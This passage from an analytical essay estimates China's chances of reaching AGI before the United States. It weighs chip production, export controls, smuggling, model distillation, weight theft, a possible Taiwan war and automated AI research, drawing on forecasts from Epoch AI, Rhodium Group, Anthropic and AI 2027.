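| Peak speed of a leading chip (4-bit operations per second) | 2 × 10^15 | 13.5 × 10^15 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |

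Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and Google and Amazon also make AI chips. Huawei's best chip does arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which puts it roughly four years behind.

One obstacle is lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows very fine lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC's transistor density at about half that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC through 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The machine had not yet made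 a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a more realistic date for that than the official target of 2028.

The more urgent obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Without enough of it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much of this memory as China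 makes would raise that to only 11%.

Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, in which China's production of the memory used in AI chips grows 18-fold in four years, Huawei would make the equivalent of only 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips that year. Nvidia is on course to make the equivalent of nearly 100 million in 2028.

Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its newest system links up to 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, although distant chips in the system exchange data more slowly. Chinese chips also have weaker software, which Epoch AI describes as buggy and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Training on Chinese chips is still possible. Meituan says it trained its one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s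 AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim, among others.

China's advantage is in electricity. The country generates more than twice as much as the United States, and in 2024 it added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity, much of it solar and wind, while the United States added about 49. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly 60% more than a server full of actual H100s. If Huawei could match Nvidia's whole 2026 output at that efficiency, the chips would need about 48 gigawatts, or a ninth of what China added in 2024. American developers may wait years for a grid connection, and local opposition to data centres is growing. But cheap power helps China only if it has enough chips to use it. If Chinese chip production grows rapidly in the 2030s, electricity could become the main limit for the United States.

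### Export controls since 2022

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the controls restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines, and also Chinese companies' use of foreign manufacturers such as TSMC. The rules on chips have changed the most.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling China top AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips |
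| October 2023 | Extension of the ban to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first rules |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip made for China, which stopped its sale |
| August 2025 | Return of the H20, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government |
| January 2026 | Licences for the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25% |
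| November 2026 | Restrictions on Chinese companies renting US chips in overseas data centres |

Over four years, the United States banned the sale of some chips to China, tightened the rules after Nvidia designed around them, and then allowed the sale of the H200, which is better than the chips it first banned. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output this year.

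US approval does not guarantee chip sales in China, because Beijing has discouraged companies from buying American chips. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Washington had blocked H20 sales until that month, but demand stayed weak afterwards.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the country's total. Trade records offer some evidence of this smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such records never match perfectly, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No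 Red Flags* that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which would be about a million H100s.

Renting chips in overseas data centres, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did, was simpler because the rules covered only sales. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026), nobody outside the cloud companies knew how much compute Chinese developers got this way. The rule of 19 November was meant to end these rentals. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, most of them in South-East Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Nvidia reportedly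 responded quickly by telling its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants soon began trying to sell their chips.

### How long the controls have to last

If strong AGI arrives in November 2030, the Metaculus median, US export controls would need to last about four more years, through at least one change of president. Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, estimates the ratio of American compute to that available to Chinese firms under two policies. One lets Chinese companies rent US chips through American cloud providers, and the other enforces strict controls and withdraws the H200 licences.

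| US policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US companies | Strong | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Rental through US companies | Weak | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict controls | Strong | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict controls | Weak | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

The ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 depends on American policy. By 2030 Chinese chip production matters just as much, because strict export controls with strong Chinese production give the same five-to-one ratio as looser controls with weak production. The United States has more compute in every row, so a collapse of the controls would shrink its lead but not eliminate it.

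Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two, partly because Washington fears retaliation. China has the means to retaliate. It has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Given the record since 2022, the rules of December 2026 are unlikely to still be in place unchanged in 2030.

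### Training runs and experiments

The claim that whoever has the most compute will win has become harder to defend. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) highlights his point that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

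backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers all of a model's training, including the later stages. A reader replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more. Even so, 10^26 operations is within China's reach. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 30% of that. At that rate, Horinger would need about seven weeks for 10^26 operations, and Colossus 2 a little over three days. If Huawei's software used the hardware less efficiently, Horinger might take three months, which would still be practical.

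But before the final training run, researchers test hundreds of ideas about a model's design, data and training, and most fail. They also use compute to generate training data and to let models practise tasks. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its research compute in the previous year for experiments and other work, rather than for the final training of released models. For this reason Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In a year, Colossus 2 could do the equivalent of about 110 training runs of 10^26 operations, and Horinger about eight. A laboratory with Horinger's capacity could train a frontier model if it knew how, but it could run far fewer experiments to learn how.

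Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some improvements help little in small models but a great deal in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory with only enough computing power for the small test might reject the design.

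Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives a rough idea of how much experiments matter:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two countries have equally good researchers but one has seven times the compute, that country makes progress 7^0.45, or 2.4, times as fast. With Rhodium Group's range of 3 to 17 times the compute, it makes progress 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. These figures don't account for copying, and Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier partly by learning from American work.

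Automating AI research could make compute matter more, because the AI systems' labour would also run on chips. In the extreme case, AI does all the research and labour is proportional to compute. The exponents then add up to 1, and seven times the compute would bring seven times the progress. This is probably the best reason to expect the American lead to grow as AGI gets closer.

The company with the most compute does not always lead, even within the United States. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, though it rents much of it out, and its best model ranked third in November. A company can also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. A developer with several times its rivals' research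 compute will usually be ahead, but good ideas, copying or a deliberate pause could outweigh that advantage over a few months.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the compute argument at length. In its first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and stops Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second scenario, Washington does nothing or loosens the controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and Anthropic warns that China might overtake America.

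Anthropic does not say how likely each scenario is. With the six-month spread used earlier, China would have a 31% chance of being first if it lagged by three months, about 2% if it lagged by 12 months, and almost none if it lagged by 24 months. If the two scenarios are equally likely, its chance is about 17%, close to the 16% implied by the present lag.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting chip sales to China. It competes with Chinese developers that charge less, and any chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China is one more for American buyers. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs". But the chip figures in Anthropic's paper hold up fairly well against other estimates. The paper puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. It also cites an estimate that stronger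 controls would give America 11 times China's compute, while Rhodium Group's estimate is 12 times.

The step from those figures to a lead of one to two years is less convincing. America already has about seven times China's compute, and China lags by about six months. Raising that ratio to 12 times would speed up America's relative progress by only about 27% under Tadepalli's formula. Doubling or quadrupling the lag in two years would require some other change too, such as an end to distillation or a much larger role for AI in research. Anthropic expects both if Washington follows its advice.

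### The argument that controls help China

Opponents of US export controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and demanding customers who find the faults in its chips and software. Epoch AI thinks this cycle has only just begun, but that it could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had already benefited from the restrictions. Huang also has a commercial interest in opposing the controls, since Nvidia wants to sell to China.

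Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on self-reliance years before the controls. China's national chip fund dates from 2014 and its *Made in China 2025* plan from 2015. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that more American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's own efforts.

Both sides of the debate over export controls may be right, but about different years. Losing access to Nvidia chips hurts Chinese laboratories immediately, while a stronger Huawei helps them mostly after 2030, when new machines and memory factories could be running. Controls therefore probably lower China's chance of being first if AGI arrives by 2030, and might raise it if AGI arrives in 2038. The objection that controls strengthen Huawei applies much more to chips than to chipmaking machines, because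 a ban on chips sends customers to Huawei while a ban on machines limits how many chips Huawei can supply. A government that wanted to slow China without helping Huawei would put most of its effort into restricting the machines.

### A war over Taiwan

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those Nvidia designs, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced logic chips at 62%. A Chinese attack or blockade could therefore cut off most of the chips the American lead depends on.

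*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a shooting war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry, and that China would gain little by capturing the rest because it could not easily get TSMC's engineers to cooperate. Factories on the Chinese mainland would suffer less unless they were bombed. Epoch AI, however, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. These claims are compatible because Epoch AI's figure covers the whole economy, including the phones and cars that China builds with imported chips. The United States has more new supply to lose if only AI chips are counted.

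America would still keep the chips it already had, so its lead would depend on when the war began. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production, China would need 26 years to make as much compute as Nvidia is shipping this year. At the optimistic rate for 2030, it would need less than two years. A war in 2027 would probably leave America ahead for years, though with slower growth, while a war in the early 2030s might let China catch up quickly.

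Such a war does not seem imminent. US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) discusses whether supply chains deter an attack, since China also depends on foreign equipment such as ASML's.

If the chance of a war over Taiwan were 2% each year, for example, it would add up to about 8% over the four years to the end of 2030. If war raised China's chance of being first from 15% to 25%, this risk would add less than one percentage point to the forecast. Over 14 years, it would add about 2.5 points. A forecaster who expects AGI soon can therefore spend relatively little time on Taiwan.

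### What would change the estimate

The November rule offers a useful test of how much compute matters. If enforcement is strict, Chinese developers will lose much of their rented and smuggled compute in 2027, and the effects should appear in their models some months later. If the lag has grown from six months to nine by early 2028, the compute argument will look strong, and China's chance of being first, assuming a six-month spread, will fall from 16% to about 7%. If the lag stays the same even though the compute ratio has risen to 12 to 1, forecasters should give compute less weight.

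The clearest warning that China was catching up would come from its factories. To meet the forecast behind Epoch AI's figures, CXMT would have to devote about 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028. Reaching that level in 2027 would mean a much faster recovery than Epoch AI expects. A Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine producing chips in volume before 2030 would matter even more, though mainly to people who expect AGI after that. A frontier model trained entirely on Huawei chips would show that software was no longer a serious obstacle, but it would be little evidence of how many experiments its developer could run.

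Large H200 sales to China would have the quickest effect on its chances. Three million chips would more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. If that cut China's expected lag from six months to four, its chance of being first would rise to 25%. Deliveries therefore matter more than export licences, and they appear in Nvidia's quarterly accounts and Chinese customs records.

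## Whether a follower can overtake

Chinese laboratories have stayed about six months behind American ones with roughly a seventh of the compute. This could mean that they are unusually good at research and will soon take the lead, or only that copying is quick, in which case they might stay close behind for years without overtaking.

The fast-follower argument supports the second explanation. A leader runs many failed experiments before it finds a method that works, while a follower can go straight to that method. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers), several laboratories built their own within months, some with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to matching it within seven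 months, even though little information about it was public.

Epoch AI describes three ways a laboratory with little compute can compete: inventing better methods than its rivals, reproducing their methods, or training on their models' output. Only inventing better methods can put it ahead. Reproducing a method takes time, since a new training run might last three months, and the leader keeps working meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their need to do research.

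But copying makes overtaking easier, because a laboratory three months behind needs a smaller breakthrough to get in front than one two years behind. China could look for that breakthrough by improving on distilled models, stealing a model, finding new methods, or automating AI research.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) a large set of questions and stores the answers. It discards the bad ones and trains its own model (the student) to predict the rest, word by word. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned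 that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

In its original, technical form, distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives an answer probability p and the student gives it q, training tries to minimise this sum over all the possible answers:

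loss = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Distillation tends to bring a model close to its teacher's level and keep it there, because the student is penalized for differing from the teacher even when it is more accurate. Suppose the teacher gets a question right 70% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A student that matches these rates has a loss of zero. A student that is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.15, so more training would push it back towards the teacher's error rate.

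Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal the full probabilities, so Chinese developers have to train on the text of the answers. One advantage of text is that, if developers can check the answers, they can discard the 30% that are wrong, and the student model may become more reliable than its teacher. But filtering cannot produce a correct answer to a problem that the teacher never solves.

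A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students from teachers of many sizes, up to 12.6 billion parameters. Some students predicted text better than their teachers. But strengthening the teacher eventually made some students worse, because they could no longer imitate it well. Distillation also had no advantage over ordinary training once the student had enough data and compute. The experiments covered the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, so they are only a rough guide to training on Claude's answers.

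Small models trained by distillation perform much worse than the model they learn from. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can still let a developer match a model trained with several times as much compute, though probably not ten times as much.

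Imitation also works less well on long tasks, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains. A student that copies each step correctly 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, and after an error it may be in a situation that the teacher's examples never covered. This might be one reason Chinese models lag further behind on long cyberattacks than on short tasks.

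### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also argued that the $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's model leaves out the cost of distilled data. They wrote only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that being aware of the distillation is not the same as directing it.

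China rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026), and an embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

Some American companies also defend distillation. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes a July letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The signers called distillation essential to building models and urged policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had pressed for the investigation, sell the models that Chinese companies are accused of copying.

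Few people dispute that Chinese companies distil American models, but people agree much less about how far distillation explains the companies' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it part of the reason for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

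Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures, reporting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. Yet Moonshot, not MiniMax, has China's best models, and DeepSeek has stayed near the top with about a ninetieth of MiniMax's exchanges. This suggests that distillation is not the main cause of Chinese progress, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic counted only the exchanges that it detected, and only with its own models.

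Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at the American institute Ai2, examined the same figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), enough to improve a model noticeably, while DeepSeek had collected too few to matter. He thinks distillation is partly a way to get around the chip shortage, since each query uses computing power in an American data centre.

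The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert disagreed in *How distillation is used today*, writing that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. Neither side has published evidence that settles the question.

American companies could make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or, as the agencies suggested, by quietly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubts that abilities built this way will last. According to Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, losing distillation would be only a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories, because the big technology companies have plenty of their own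 data. Chinese laboratories could also pay experts to write out solutions, as American ones do. Distillation has probably shortened China's lag, but losing it would probably not leave Chinese laboratories years behind.

### Passing the teacher with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, so the model can learn from its own attempts without a teacher. It can therefore learn to solve problems that no earlier model has solved.

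*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American company Zyphra, argues that most of the large gains in ability now come from reinforcement learning. Distilled answers mainly give the model a good starting point, and they aren't essential. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning, although this was less efficient.

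A model trained by distillation sometimes outperforms the model it learned from. Lambert cites Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, which for a time was better than the larger Opus. He credits this largely to Anthropic's good internal distillation from Opus.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, passed the teacher on purpose. They started with a small Qwen model and used reinforcement learning to make several specialists from it, each better in one field. They then trained the original model to move in the same direction as the specialists, but further. For a question with two possible answers, their rule is:

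log-odds of student = λ × log-odds of teacher + (1 − λ) × log-odds of original model

With λ = 1, the student learns to copy the teacher, and with a higher λ it aims past the teacher. If the original model gets a question right 20% of the time and the teacher 40%, setting λ to 1.25 gives the student a target of 46%. In tests on mathematics and programming, a single student trained this way beat all of its specialist teachers.

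Chinese developers could not easily use this method to surpass Claude or GPT. It requires the teacher's probabilities, which American companies keep private, and the teachers that Yang and colleagues' models surpassed were versions of the same small model. The method would help a laboratory combine its own specialist models, but that does not put China ahead of the United States.

Reinforcement learning can make a Chinese model better than the American model it was distilled from, but by then the American company will probably have a newer one. Reinforcement learning also requires chips, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts. Companies with the most users may also have an advantage. In his mid-2026 predictions for Interconnects, Lambert expected American companies to pull ahead by training on the work people do with tools like Claude Code. Distillation therefore helps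 a follower reach the point where reinforcement learning becomes productive, but compute and data matter more after that.

### Stealing a model

Stealing a model's weights would give a more exact copy than any method of distillation. The thief could run the model immediately, with its full capabilities, without paying to train it. The thief could also remove the developer's restrictions, train the model further and use it for research.

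A thief who stole a model's weights would not get the chips needed to run many copies, or the training data, software and experience used to build the model. Without those, the thief might struggle to build a successor. Stolen methods do not provide a working system, but they can improve later models. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

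*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes what might follow a theft of weights. In this scenario, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its leading company is about six months behind the best American one. The Communist Party begins to merge the country's AI projects. Its spies believe they will get only one chance to steal a model, because the Americans will notice and improve their security, so the leaders decide to wait for a better model instead of taking the current one. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which triples the speed of its owner's research on algorithms.

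The theft does not put China in front. While the Chinese company works out how to run Agent-2 efficiently, the American company uses thousands of copies of it to develop Agent-3, which raises its research speed-up from three times to four. If China stayed at three, then after four months it would have done 12 months' worth of ordinary research and the Americans 16, which would put China more than a month behind again. Its smaller supply of chips would widen the gap. By October 2027 in the scenario, China is two months behind instead of six.

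The scenario is a story by a few forecasters, so China's failure to overtake is an assumption, not a finding. The forecasters have since compared it with events in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), and found that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. They judged a six-month Chinese lag "basically right" and 12% still a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. But the national merger, which the scenario dated to mid-2026, had apparently not happened. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were as secure as the scenario had assumed, and weaker security would make a theft easier.

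AI Futures Project still considers theft plausible. Its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, again has China more than six months behind and stealing a leading model. A stolen AGI would not normally count as a Chinese win, so China would have to steal a model slightly short of AGI and finish it before the American owner does. That would require China to work very quickly or the American company to pause.

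### New methods and the people who find them

Chinese laboratories have invented methods that others now use. The clearest examples are from DeepSeek:

- **Multi-head latent attention (MLA)** compresses the notes a model keeps on the text it has already read, so that long documents take much less memory. Moonshot adopted it for Kimi K2, and the French company Mistral for its Large 3 model.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** simplifies reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and training rewards each answer for being better than the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The right answers are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate that average. Ai2 and Nvidia have both used versions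 of GRPO.

Another Chinese developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, won a best paper award in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for improving the way models direct their attention. American developers also learn directly from Chinese models. The start-up Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

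These contributions are strong evidence that Chinese laboratories do more than copy, but MLA and GRPO mostly make existing kinds of model cheaper. Epoch AI credits the larger changes, including modern language models and reasoning models, to OpenAI and Google, and suggests that their compute made these discoveries easier. Publishing also limits China's gain, because an American company can read DeepSeek's paper and apply the method with several times as many chips. To overtake by invention, a Chinese laboratory would need an idea that rivals could not copy before the laboratory reached AGI.

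Openness may still help China as a whole. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks open models will most likely stay six to nine months behind, and that only a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training, could change that. But he considers China the most likely place for such a discovery, because its laboratories build on one another's published work. Silicon Valley's researchers also share ideas, though mostly in private conversation.

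China has plenty of able researchers. MacroPolo, a former Chicago think tank, estimated that Chinese institutions employed 28% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022, up from 11% in 2019, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China, so DeepSeek did not depend on researchers returning from America.

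American companies can still outbid Chinese ones for AI researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI calculates that the gap is about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. It also says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Talent seems to be a much smaller handicap for China than chips, but it is not a large enough advantage to make up for the handicap in chips.

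Some Chinese institutes are working on alternatives to large language models. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Song-Chun founded in 2020, aims to build AI that learns many tasks from little data, as children do. In 2024 it presented Tong Tong, a virtual child whose abilities it likened to a three- or four-year-old's. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has built models that imitate the electrical spikes of brain cells, though one of them, SpikingBrain, was built from an Alibaba language model. Neither approach has produced a system close to the leading models in general ability. These approaches probably have well under a 1% chance of reaching AGI first if it arrives by 2030, and a higher chance if language models stall.

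### Automated AI research

Automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Suppose an American laboratory builds a system that triples the speed of its research, and a Chinese laboratory reaches the same level six months later. In those six months, the American laboratory would do as much research as it used to do in 18. The table shows when each laboratory would reach AGI, counting from the day the American system starts work. The Chinese laboratory might get a smaller speed-up because it has fewer chips.

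| Ordinary research still needed for AGI | American laboratory, 3 times as fast | Chinese laboratory, 3 times as fast | Chinese laboratory, 2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 4 | Month 10 | Month 12 |
| 36 months | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |

If AGI needs only another 12 months of research at the ordinary pace, the American laboratory finishes before the Chinese one has automated researchers. If both get the same speed-up, China stays six months behind, but there is much less time for luck to change the order. If the shorter time halved the spread from six months to three, China's chance of being first would fall from 16% to about 2%. If China's speed-up were smaller, its lag would also grow.

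In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading American company is improving algorithms 50 times as fast by September 2027 as people could without AI. At that pace, China's two-month lag equals about eight years of ordinary research.

The real figures are much lower, but they are rising quickly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In an April survey, its employees estimated that AI made them code four times as fast on average, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. People tend to overrate such tools, and a METR study measured a speed-up of only 4% to 20%, though METR thought its figures were too low because enthusiasts were less likely to take part. In the August update to *AI 2027*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubles coding speed. He expects the gain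 above normal speed to double every five months until companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI, a point he associates with a speed-up of about 20 times.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right about the trend, a laboratory six months behind would have a coding speed-up of about 1.4 when the leader's is 2, and about 9 when the leader's is 20. If faster coding is treated as extra research labour, Tadepalli's formula, which gives that labour an exponent of 0.55, converts these speed-ups into rates of progress. With equal compute, the leader would have a real but not explosive advantage, progressing 1.2 times as fast as the follower when its coding speed-up is 2 and 1.5 times as fast when it is 20.

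Chinese developers publish less about how much of their work their models do. MiniMax said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could do 30% to 50% of the work in one of its reinforcement learning teams. That is a narrower measure than Anthropic's, and MiniMax has a commercial reason to give a high figure. There appear to be no comparable figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Chinese developers can use their own coding agents, and probably American ones through intermediaries, so their tools may be only a few months behind those on public sale, but American laboratories can also use their own unreleased models.

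A lack of compute could keep the speed-up small even at the leading laboratory, because AIs doing research have to wait for experiments just as people do. In *AI 2027*, a workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best programmers, each working 30 times as fast as a person, speeds up progress only fourfold. This limit would not necessarily help China, which has less compute for experiments.

Leaks would help China more. Ord guessed that the main ideas from even a very secure project would get out within two months to two years. But if research is moving three times as fast as usual, an idea that leaks after two months is behind by what would normally be six months of progress. A laboratory might also keep its best model to itself, which would stop rivals from distilling it.

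Diminishing returns in AI research may give China its best chance of catching up. *AI 2027* gives the example of AI that makes research 100 times as fast. If the cost of training a given model had been halving every year, it would now halve about every four days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the good ideas ran out. The leader's progress would then stall within weeks, and followers could catch up. But this could help China reach AGI first only if the leader stalled before reaching AGI itself.

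### Telling overtaking from following

The best evidence of overtaking would be a Chinese model that solved problems every American model had failed, because it could not have copied the correct answers from an American model. Lambert mentions CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. A Chinese lead on CritPt would be much stronger evidence than another high score on a familiar programming test.

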